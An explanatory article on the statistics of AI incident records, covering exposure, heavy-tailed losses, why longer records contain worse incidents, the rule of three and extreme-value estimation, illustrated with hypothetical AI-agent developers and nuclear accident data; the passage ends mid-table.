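# Measuring the worst incidents in the records of deployed AI systems

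## What an incident record contains

An incident record lists the times a deployed AI system caused harm or nearly did. The developer, a regulator, or volunteers who collect news reports may keep it. Customers, journalists and officials who read it tend to remember the worst entry, and they often judge the system and its developer by that entry. How much they can infer from it is a statistical question, and the answer depends on facts about the record that people seldom mention alongside the entry.

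Suppose two developers, A and B, each sell an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as paying invoices or updating databases with little supervision. The worst incident in A's record cost a customer $100,000, and the worst in B's cost $10 million. The difference may be because B's agent is more dangerous. It may also be because B's customers gave their agent far more work, because B found and reported failures that A missed, or because B recorded a series of smaller losses as one incident when A would have recorded them separately.

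### The basic terms

An incident is an event that someone recorded because an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The rule for what counts differs between records. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near harms (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*), while the European Union's AI Act excludes them from its "serious incidents", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who quotes a record therefore needs to give its rule. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) give theirs in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They counted unintentional events at nuclear energy facilities that killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of property damage. Their 174 accidents are a useful real counterpart to A and B because each has an estimated cost.

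Severity is the size of an incident's harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for assessing AI risk, describes it as the "magnitude or intensity of negative impacts". It can be an amount, such as dollars or injuries, or a rank on a scale from minor to severe. Amounts take work to calculate. For example, Wheatley and colleagues added up the costs of destroyed property, evacuation, clean-up, lost output, fines and insurance claims, and counted each death as $6 million, a step they call "imperfect and full of controversies".

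Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. The natural unit of exposure is the mile for a self-driving car and the task for A and B. For nuclear power, Wheatley and colleagues used the number of reactors in operation each year. A record's length is the total exposure it covers, rather than calendar time. A year in which an agent performs 100 million tasks therefore gives a record ten times as long as a year in which it performs 10 million.

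Detection, meaning whether anyone noticed an incident, reported it and entered it in the record, is rarely complete. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Small failures are the easiest to miss, so Wheatley and colleagues left accidents below $20 million out of their analysis of the largest losses. A very harmful failure is harder to overlook, but it may never appear in the developer's logs if the harm is spread thinly across many people. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count of incidents does not separate how readily people report, how widely they use the system and how often its use causes harm, and that analysts too easily mistake missing data for an absence of harm.

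The largest observed incident is the one with the highest severity in the record. Statisticians call it the sample maximum.

### Four quantities that people confuse

The two worst losses are only a small part of what A's and B's records contain. The rest changes the picture.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 million tasks | 100 million tasks |
| Incidents in the record | 10 | 100 |
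| Incidents per million tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Median loss | about $3,400 | about $3,900 |
| Largest loss | $100,000 | $10 million |

B's agent did ten times as much work as A's and had ten times as many incidents, so the two agents fail at the same rate. The median cost of an incident, which half the incidents exceed and half fall below, is also about the same. Only the worst incidents differ greatly in cost, and a longer record tends to contain a worse one even when nothing else differs. Based on the table, A and B could be selling the same agent.

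The table has separate rows for how often incidents happen, how severe a typical one is, and how severe the worst one so far was. It has no row for how severe the worst future incident could be, which is usually what a customer or a regulator most wants to know. Nobody has observed that quantity, and it has no single value because it depends on how much the agent will do. A usable version of the question sets a horizon and a probability. For example, what loss has a one-in-ten chance of being reached or exceeded during the next 100 million tasks?

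These quantities can move in opposite directions. Wheatley and colleagues found that nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer from the 1970s onwards, falling to an estimated 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year in 2015. The median cost of these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the costliest accidents exceeded the rest by a much wider margin after 1980 than before. Until the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, someone who tracked only the rate and the median would have thought the industry was getting steadily safer.

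One explanation from Wheatley and colleagues is that tighter safety controls suppress small and moderate accidents while still allowing rare, extreme ones. They also allow that the industry may have begun to report more of its small events after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which would lower the median without any change in the reactors. The comparison uses 44 accidents before 1980 and 59 after, too few to determine how much each explanation contributes.

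### Amounts and ranks

Most AI incident data come as ranks. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), many repositories use labels such as minor, moderate and severe because numerical severity scores are often missing or inconsistent between sources. These labels order incidents by severity but don't measure how much more severe one is than another.

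The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that a statistic is legitimate for such labels if it still holds after every relabelling that the scale permits. A scale of ranks permits any relabelling that keeps the order. If one record has three incidents at level 2, and another has two at level 1 and one at level 4, the average level is 2 in both. Renaming the four levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 keeps their order but changes the averages to 10 for the first record and 334 for the second. Renaming them 1, 5, 6 and 7 instead gives averages of 5 and 3, so which record has the higher average depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The first record has the higher median under every labelling that keeps the order. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens therefore allowed medians and percentiles for ranks but held that, strictly speaking, means "ought not to be used", although he conceded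 that researchers who broke the rule often got fruitful results.

The worst incident in a record also remains the worst when the severity categories are relabelled, as long as their order is kept. Ranks are therefore enough to establish that one record's worst incident was worse than another's, if the two fall in different categories. Ranks don't measure how much worse it was, and they can't be used to compare incidents within a single category.

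That last limit matters most at the top of a scale, where the worst incidents are grouped together. Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use a voluntary scale to rate nuclear events on their territory from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, but Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, reported cost estimates of $259 billion for Chernobyl and $166 billion for Fukushima. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that Fukushima would need a rating between 10 and 11 to fit the relation between rating and cost at the lower levels. The mismatch shows that a top category gives little information about the size of the incidents in it, though it doesn't prove that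 either event was rated wrongly, because INES isn't meant to measure cost.

AI scales have the same problem below the top level. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, uses five levels, and its "Severe" level covers financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion. Two incidents can therefore share that label when one cost a hundred times as much as the other. The label also covers mass casualties and the breakdown of democratic institutions, and no measurement could confirm the judgement that these very different harms are equal. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) described both difficulties in the rating tables that companies and governments use for risk, where risks of very different size can get identical ratings and different people can fill in the categories differently. When there are several kinds of harm,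 it can even be unclear which incident is the worst. Giudici and colleagues work with a tracker that rates every incident on ten kinds of harm, and the incident with the worst financial rating may not have the worst rating for physical injury.

In its leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, the IAEA tells readers not to use the scale to compare the safety of facilities, organisations or countries, because events at level 2 and above are too few for statistics and countries differ in how they report minor ones. Neither reason has much to do with the scale's use of ranks, and both would apply to A and B even if every loss were recorded to the exact dollar.

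Recording incidents as amounts also requires judgement. In their 2015 analysis, Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Chernobyl at $32 billion, which made Fukushima the largest accident by far. A later estimate for Chernobyl, reported by Hakner, is eight times as high. That estimate made Chernobyl the largest observed incident, although no new accident had happened.

### Heavy tails

A distribution describes how often incidents of each size occur. Its tail is the part that describes the rare, large ones. B's 100 losses follow a simple pattern, which makes their tail easy to see: the second largest is a quarter of the largest, the third is a ninth, and in general the *k*th largest is $10 million divided by *k*². (A's ten losses follow the same pattern, starting from $100,000.)

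| Rank of the loss in B's record | Loss |
|---|---|
| Largest | $10,000,000 |
| 2nd | $2,500,000 |
| 3rd | $1,111,000 |
| 10th | $100,000 |
| 50th | $4,000 |
| 100th | $1,000 |

The 100 losses total $16.35 million, and the largest makes up 61% of that. Without it, the average loss drops from about $163,500 to about $64,100, while the median changes by less than $100. By contrast, if the 100 losses rose from $1,000 to $100,000 in equal steps, they would total $5.05 million and the largest would make up 2%.

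B's record has a heavy tail, which means that very large incidents are likely enough that one can cost more than all the others combined. The tail follows a power law, in which the share of incidents that cost more than *x* falls in proportion to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. A smaller α means a heavier tail. In B's record α is ½, so quadrupling *x* halves the number of incidents that cost more than *x*. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average of a growing record then never settles, because another huge loss eventually pushes it up. Real losses have an upper limit, because the world contains a finite amount of property, but that limit may be far above any loss in the record.

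Such tails occur in real data. Wheatley and colleagues estimated an α of 0.5 to 0.6 for the cost of nuclear accidents after 1980. Hakner reported later data on 216 events, in which Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost five times as much as all the others combined. We would need data about AI agents to know whether their harms have a tail of this kind.

Predicting future incidents from a record usually relies on two further assumptions. One is that incidents are independent, meaning that knowing about one would not change anyone's estimate of another. Wheatley and colleagues consider this sensible for accidents at separate nuclear plants. It is harder to defend for B, whose customers all run copies of one agent. If a single flaw causes forty failures on the same morning, the forty new entries in B's record are not separate pieces of evidence.

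The other assumption is stationarity, meaning that the incident rate and the distribution of severity stay the same throughout the record. Wheatley and colleagues tested the severity part by comparing nuclear accidents before and after 1980. If both periods had shared one distribution, a difference as large as the one they found would have turned up only about 1.5% of the time, so they analysed the later accidents separately. They found no sign of a change between the 1980s and the years from 1990 to 2014. Some nuclear experts object that such analysis is hopeless because the industry alters its plants after every major accident, so the next accident never happens to quite the same system. Wheatley and colleagues answer that people and firms also learn from their losses, yet insurers still find stable patterns in those losses. That is a fair answer for reactors, which change slowly, but B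 can replace the model inside its agent overnight.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical results show exactly how the largest incident behaves under assumptions such as independence, but they cannot show whether a real record meets those assumptions. In experiments on language models, researchers control the exposure and can repeat a query thousands of times, but the conditions are artificial. Public incident databases cover the widest range of harms but seldom include exposure, and Mengesha and colleagues use their counts only as a lower bound on the true harm. Driving records can include both miles driven and official crash filings, which Mengesha and colleagues place in their top tier of evidence. The incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 come closest to the case of A and B. These disclosures often include technical detail that no outsider could have gathered, but the developers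 had a lot of influence over what to look for and what to publish.

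## Why longer records contain worse incidents

B's worst loss was a hundred times A's, and B's longer record is enough to explain the difference. The largest of many incidents tends to exceed the largest of a few, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The distribution of the largest incident

Let F(*x*) be the probability that a single incident has a severity of *x* or less. The losses of A and B both fit the same distribution, in which every loss is at least $1,000 and the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is the square root of 1,000/*x*. The probability that a loss exceeds $10 million is therefore 0.01, and F($10 million) is 0.99.

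The largest of *n* incidents is below *x* only if all *n* of them are, which is how *Extremes and Records* (2019) begins its treatment of maxima. If the incidents are independent, the probability that all of them are below *x* is the product of the separate probabilities. If they also share one distribution, those probabilities are equal, so

P(largest of *n* incidents ≤ *x*) = F(*x*) × F(*x*) × … × F(*x*) = F(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

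Unless *x* is the most severe harm possible, F(*x*) is less than 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. For A's ten incidents, 0.99<sup>10</sup> is 0.904, so the chance of at least one loss above $10 million is 9.6%. For B's hundred incidents, 0.99<sup>100</sup> is 0.366, so the chance is 63%. B's worst loss was also very unlikely to be as low as A's, because the probability that a hundred such incidents all stay at or below $100,000 is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000.

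### How fast the maximum grows

The typical maximum in a record of *n* incidents is roughly the severity that one incident in *n* exceeds, since the record should contain about one incident that large. Solving 1 − F(*x*) = 1/*n* for *x* gives this severity.

With an exponential tail, the probability of exceeding *x* is *e*<sup>−*x*/*s*</sup>, where the scale unit *s* sets how quickly large incidents become rare. The solution is *x* = *s* ln *n*. Multiplying the number of incidents by ten adds *s* ln 10, or about 2.3 scale units, to *x*, whether the record grows from 10 incidents to 100 or from a million to ten million.

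With a power-law tail, the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is (*x*₀/*x*)<sup>α</sup>, where *x*₀ is the smallest loss. Setting this equal to 1/*n* gives *x* = *x*₀*n*<sup>1/α</sup>, so ten times as many incidents multiply the typical maximum by 10<sup>1/α</sup>. This factor is about 3.2 when α is 2, 10 when α is 1, and 100 when α is ½, as it is for A and B. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), a review, gives the same two patterns of growth for long records.

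The formula gives $100,000 for A and $10 million for B, which are the worst losses in their records. Each developer's worst loss is what we would expect from its number of incidents.

The median maximum, which a record's largest loss has an even chance of exceeding, is the *x* at which F(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup> equals ½. It grows in nearly the same way. In this table, the exponential losses average $1,000 and the power-law losses start at $1,000.

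| Tail | Median maximum of 10 incidents | Of 100 incidents | Of 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $2,700 | $5,000 | $7,300 |
| Power law, α = 2 | $3,900 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Power law, α = 1 | $14,900 | $145,000 | $1.44 million |
| Power law, α = ½ | $223,000 | $21 million | $2.08 billion |

The bottom row is plausible. Wheatley and colleagues estimated α at 0.5 to 0.6 for nuclear accidents after 1980, which implies that a record with ten times as many accidents would have a typical maximum 46 to 100 times as large. The growth must slow as the maximum nears the upper limit on real losses.

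Chance also strongly affects any single maximum. Under the distribution that A and B share, the largest of a hundred losses would fall between $1.1 million and $3.8 billion nine times out of ten. With an exponential tail, the corresponding range is about 4 scale units wide, still more than the 2.3 units that a tenfold longer record adds. Two equally safe developers with records of the same length could therefore have very different worst incidents.

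### Whose worst incident is worse

If A's and B's agents are equally risky, each of the 110 incidents in their combined records is equally likely to be the worst. B's record contains 100 of them, so the probability that the worst incident is B's is 100/110, or about 91%.

The formula for the maximum gives the same answer. If *f* is the probability density of a single loss, the density of B's largest loss at *x* is 100F(*x*)<sup>99</sup>*f*(*x*), and all ten of A's losses are below *x* with probability F(*x*)<sup>10</sup>. Multiplying the two and adding up over every *x* gives

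∫ 100 F(*x*)<sup>109</sup> *f*(*x*) d*x* = 100/110 = 10/11.

The result doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, so it holds for both mild and catastrophic harms. It also holds if we know only the exposure and not the number of incidents, because when the risk per task is equal, the worst incident is equally likely to come from any of the 110 million tasks, and 100 million of those are B's. A single flaw may cause forty failures in one morning without changing the result, provided such flaws are equally common per task in both agents. Ties do change it, and they are frequent when a record gives only ranks, because both developers may have an incident in the top category.

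The fact that B had the worse incident is therefore very weak evidence that B's agent is riskier. If B's agent had twice as many incidents per task as A's, the probability that B would have the worse incident would rise only from 10/11 (91%) to 20/21 (95%). Someone who began with even odds between "equally risky" and "twice as risky" should end at about 49 to 51. It would have been more informative if A had had the worse incident, since the probability of that is 9% if the agents are equally risky and 50% if A's agent is ten times as risky per task.

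Judging developers by their worst incident therefore penalises those whose systems are used more. The same bias affects comparisons of one developer over time, since a product whose use grows every year will tend to have incidents worse than any before, even if it never becomes less safe.

Dividing the worst loss by the exposure does not make the two records comparable. A's worst loss comes to 1 cent per task and B's to 10 cents, so B still looks ten times as dangerous. If α were 2, the same division would overcorrect, and the longer record would look about three times as safe as the shorter one. With an exponential tail, dividing the medians in the table by exposure would make it look more than five times as safe. Division works for the number of incidents because the expected number grows in proportion to exposure, but the typical maximum does so only when α is 1. A fair comparison requires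 fitting a tail to each record to estimate the loss that each agent is expected to exceed once in the same amount of work.

### A record with no severe incident

Suppose a third developer, C, sells an agent that has completed 20 million tasks without a severe incident, defined here as a loss of $10 million or more. C's record may contain smaller losses, but C wants to present the lack of severe incidents as proof of safety.

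Let *p* be the probability that a task causes a severe loss. If tasks are independent and *p* stays constant, the probability that none of *n* tasks causes a severe loss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of at least one severe loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this formula to software that controls aircraft and reactors.

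A clean record can't establish that *p* is zero, but it makes large values of *p* implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>, which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for any *n* above 30 and asked surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications.

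For C, the upper bound is 3 divided by 20 million, or 15 severe losses per 100 million tasks. Having no severe incidents in 20 million tasks is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Under the distribution used so far, B's agent causes about one severe loss per 100 million tasks, so it has an 82% chance of completing 20 million tasks without one. C would need 300 million tasks without a severe loss to bring its upper bound down to B's rate.

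The bound is also easy to misuse in a comparison. Comparing C's upper bound of 15 with the single severe loss in B's 100 million tasks makes the developer with the clean record look fifteen times worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against applying the rule of three to the option with no events and another method to the rest. B's own 95% upper bound is about 4.7 per 100 million tasks. An upper bound depends on how much has been observed as well as how dangerous the agent may be, and C's is still about three times as high as B's only because C has less evidence.

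### What the rule of three assumes

C's 20 million tasks count as 20 million separate tests only if their outcomes are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when they aren't. Its model has one parameter for how often the software fails and another for the probability that a failure is directly followed by another. In the extreme case, the software either passes every test or fails every test, so a million tests provide no more information than one. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands on average could then pass any number of tests with a probability of just under 0.9999.

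Less extreme cases can also greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose C's customers send tasks in runs of 1,000 near-identical invoices, and the agent handles each run either all correctly or all wrongly. The record then contains only 20,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on *p* rises a thousandfold, from 1.5 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10,000.

Salako and Zhao also calculated how confident a cautious assessor could be that a system's failure rate meets a target, if the assessor starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that test results cluster in this way. The assessor's confidence rose at first as clean tests accumulated, then fell towards zero. The calculation assumes the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, in which only systems that miss the target have clustered results. In that case, a system that meets the target will almost certainly fail at some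 point in an extremely long series of tests, while one that misses it may pass them all, so an extremely long clean run is evidence that the system misses the target. The calculation doesn't show that long clean runs are usually bad news, but it does show that more tests of the same kind can't settle a doubt about whether the tests are independent.

The second assumption is that C detects every severe loss. If C notices only half of them, the rule of three limits only that half, and the bound on all severe losses doubles to 30 per 100 million tasks. C may not know what share it notices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers haven't removed this difficulty from testing. Engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that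 checks the answers is correct.

The rule also assumes that the system doesn't change. If C replaced the model inside its agent after 18 million tasks, only the last 2 million are direct evidence about the current agent, and the bound becomes ten times weaker. But discarding the earlier tasks can be less cautious than keeping them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an earlier result for software that fails during testing and is then repaired. Restarting the count from zero is less cautious than keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing, because a fresh count erases the evidence of the failure.

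### The limit on proof from clean operation

Butler and Finelli asked what it would take to demonstrate the reliability that aviation demands. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces that to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

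Finding and fixing bugs was too slow to reach the required failure rate. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six programs to extrapolate how each program's failure rate would fall as programmers removed bugs. For one program, they predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered running three separately written versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could confirm independence at the required level without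 the testing that the method was meant to avoid.

The limit depends on how often a system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the same requirement, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. AI agents can complete millions of tasks quickly, so they can build up a record of clean tasks much faster than an aircraft can build up flying hours. But every increase in use adds future tasks in which the agent could fail, just as driving more miles gives self-driving cars more chances to fail.

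Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expressed the limit in a form that is easier to apply to the future. Suppose an observer has no prior knowledge of a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the probability that a further period *t* will also be free of failure is

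*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The chance of another clean period of the same length is therefore one half. C's agent has a one-in-two chance of completing its next 20 million tasks without a severe loss, and a one-in-six chance of completing its next 100 million without one.

The same fraction applies to a record that already has a worst incident. If nothing about the system or its use changes, the worst incident of the whole period is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The chance that the next *t* of exposure brings an incident worse than any in the first *t*₀ is therefore *t*/(*t*₀ + *t*). For A, the chance of a new worst incident in the next 100 million tasks is 10/11.

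### Combining prior evidence with testing

Before testing a system, engineers usually know how it works, how earlier versions performed and what its safeguards are. With Bayesian statistics, they can express that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for different failure rates, and then update it with the test results. A good prior can reduce the testing needed.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in 1993 but thought the gain was small unless the prior was already very strong. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing without failure that a system has an even chance of running for a further million hours without failure. The observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points. A developer's good history doesn't help much either. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently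 reliable products in *n* attempts, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next product will also be sufficiently reliable is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes in five attempts, the next product still has a one-in-seven chance of failing to meet the standard.

Later researchers looked for priors that are no stronger than the evidence supports. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach in which an assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, and then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Salako and Muhammad used a version of this method to calculate how many failure-free demands would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will also succeed. With a standard prior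 that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the answer was 4,602. When the assessor kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges, the number rose roughly tenfold, to between 39,000 and 47,000. Salako and Muhammad agree that Bayesian methods can ease the limit that Butler and Finelli described, but add that, for very high reliability, the assessor's initial beliefs will strongly influence the answer.

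Some statisticians think this much caution is a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious bounds can distort further calculations. If a bank runs ten agents and adds up their 95% upper bounds, the total will be far higher than a 95% bound on their combined risk. The objection is persuasive for comparisons such as B and C, where a worst-case assumption can count against whichever developer has the shorter record. It is less persuasive when a regulator must decide whether to allow a single system whose failure could kill people, because the regulator may reasonably want to know whether the system is acceptable even on the least favourable reading of the evidence.

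In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini still considered their original argument valid but rejected the idea that it sets one numerical limit for all software. The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it. One option they had discussed in 1993 was to design systems that don't need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well. C could similarly have a separate, simpler program block any payment above a fixed amount. That could be stronger evidence against a $10 million loss than another 20 million clean tasks, provided C could show that its agent can't reach the same total through many smaller payments.

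## Estimating incidents worse than any yet seen

A has a ten-in-eleven chance of a new worst incident in its next 100 million tasks. That probability is the same whatever the shape of the tail, so it doesn't indicate how large the loss would be, which an insurer setting a price or a regulator setting a limit also needs to know. Analysts estimate the size of the loss with extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, by fitting a curve to the largest incidents in a record and extending it past the worst one. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, describe the aim as predicting events more severe than those already recorded, so that people can prepare for them.

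The method works because the largest of many measurements tends to follow one of a known family of curves, just as the average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve for almost any kind of measurement. There are two standard ways to use this result.

### The largest incident in each block

The largest of *n* independent incidents is at most *x* with probability F(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where F(*x*) is the probability that any one incident is at most *x*. Nobody knows F exactly for a real record, and small errors in F(*x*) grow quickly when it is raised to the *n*th power. An analyst who estimates F(*x*) as 0.98 when it is really 0.99 will calculate a 13% chance that a hundred incidents are all at most *x*, when the true chance is 37%.

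The block-maxima method avoids F and models the maximum directly. If the largest of *n* incidents, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as *n* grows, that distribution must be a generalised extreme value distribution:

G(*z*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]<sup>−1/ξ</sup>}.

G(*z*) is the probability that the largest incident in a block is *z* or less. The parameter μ sets where typical maxima lie, and σ sets how widely they spread. The tail shape ξ matters most for extrapolation. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp{−*e*<sup>−(*z*−μ)/σ</sup>}, which suits exponential tails. A negative ξ means severity has an upper limit of μ − σ/ξ.

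To fit the model, an analyst divides the record into blocks, keeps only the largest incident in each, and finds the values of μ, σ and ξ that make those maxima most probable. Blocks are often years, but for a product whose use is growing they should contain equal exposure, such as 10 million tasks. The fitted curve then gives the return level for *T* blocks, the severity that one block in *T* exceeds on average:

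μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/*T*)]<sup>−ξ</sup> − 1}.

The drawback is that the method discards most of the data. Ten years of incidents yield ten annual maxima, and a year with three enormous losses contributes only one value, as a quiet year does.

### Incidents above a threshold

The other method keeps every incident above a high threshold *u*. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which these incidents exceed *u* approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

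P(X − *u* > *y*, given that X > *u*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>.

When ξ is zero, this becomes *e*<sup>−*y*/σ</sup>. The same formula covers Pareto tails, exponential tails and tails with an upper limit, depending on the sign of ξ (slides by Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005, *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*). The tail shape is the same as in the block-maxima model, but σ differs.

The analyst subtracts *u* from every loss above it, fits σ and ξ to the results, and separately estimates λ, the number of such losses per unit of exposure. Over an amount of exposure *N*, the expected number of losses above the threshold is λ*N*, so the return level is

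*u* + (σ/ξ)[(λ*N*)<sup>ξ</sup> − 1].

Because *N* can be any amount of exposure, an analyst can use the formula to compare A and B over the same 100 million tasks.

### Choosing the threshold

Both models are exact only in the limit where the threshold or the block size grows without bound, and *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) explains that no real record allows this. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) warns that losses are strictly Pareto only above a threshold that may be very large. Raising the threshold keeps ordinary incidents from distorting the estimate of the tail, but raising it too far leaves hardly any incidents to estimate the tail from.

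If the generalised Pareto model holds above *u*, it also holds above any higher threshold *v*, with the same ξ and a new scale of σ + ξ(*v* − *u*). *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains* (Michelucci and Venturini, 2025) therefore recommends fitting the model at a series of thresholds, plotting the estimates of ξ, and choosing the lowest threshold in the range where they stay roughly constant. Another common check is to plot the average amount by which losses exceed each threshold. This plot is flat for an exponential tail and a rising straight line for a power law with a finite mean.

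Wheatley and colleagues' estimate of α for nuclear accidents stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for every threshold from $20 million to $1 billion. It fell at thresholds below $20 million, which they note is typical when small events go unreported. If a developer misses many of its small incidents, the tail of its incident distribution could therefore appear heavier than it is.

For power-law tails there is also a simple estimate of ξ, the Hill estimator. It takes the *k* largest losses, divides each by the next one down the list, the (*k*+1)th largest, and averages the natural logarithms of the results:

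ξ ≈ (1/*k*) × [ln(*x*₁/*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>) + … + ln(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>)].

The Hill estimator puts ξ at 1.77 from B's ten largest losses and 1.92 from its fifty largest, and the true value is 2. The five largest losses give 1.67 for both A and B, even though B's are a hundred times as large, because the estimator depends only on the ratios between losses. Its standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, is about ξ/√*k* for *k* losses, or about 0.75 for those five. The estimator gives a positive number for any set of unequal losses, so a positive estimate isn't evidence that a tail is heavy.

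### A worked example

Suppose a developer, D, has recorded four losses a year above $1 million for ten years, while use of its agent stayed constant. The scale σ is $1 million. The return levels then depend only on the tail shape.

| Tail shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.7 million | $7.0 million |
| 0.5 | $11.6 million | $39 million |
| 1 | $40 million | $400 million |

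For ξ = 0.5, the 10-year figure is 1 + 2 × (√40 − 1), where 40 is the number of losses above the threshold that D expects in ten years. The names of these levels can mislead, because a loss above the 100-year level has about a 10% chance of happening within the next ten years. A hundred firms like D should expect one such loss a year among them.

D's 40 losses are too few to show which row of the table is right. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√40, which is 0.24 if the estimate is 0.5. The usual 95% range then runs from about 0.04 to 0.96. Even if D knew the scale exactly, the 100-year level could be anything from $8 million to more than $300 million. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 900 losses above the threshold, or 225 years at D's current rate.

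Banks and insurers often express the same estimate as value at risk, the amount that a loss exceeds with a chosen small probability. If θ is the share of all losses that exceed the threshold, the value at risk at confidence level *q* is

*u* + (σ/ξ){[θ/(1 − *q*)]<sup>ξ</sup> − 1},

a formula that Dodson derives in *Extreme Value Theory*. If D has 100 incidents a year and four exceed $1 million, θ is 0.04. With ξ = 0.5, the 99.9% value at risk for a single incident is $11.6 million, the same as the 10-year level, because ten years contain 1,000 incidents.

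Value at risk doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average of those losses. Dodson's formula for it applies only when ξ is below 1:

*u* + (σ/ξ){[θ/(1 − *q*)]<sup>ξ</sup>/(1 − ξ) − 1}.

For D, the expected shortfall is $24 million if ξ is 0.5. If ξ is 0.9, the value at risk rises to $31 million but the expected shortfall rises to $307 million. A contract that limits D's value at risk could therefore leave its customers exposed to losses ten times as large.

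### When the mean is infinite

At ξ = 1, the expected shortfall and the average loss both become infinite. We can see why by dividing D's losses above $1 million into tenfold bands and calculating how much each band adds to their average.

| Size of loss | Added to the average if ξ = 0.5 | Added to the average if ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $0.6 million | $2.3 million |
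| $100 million to $1 billion | $0.07 million | $2.3 million |

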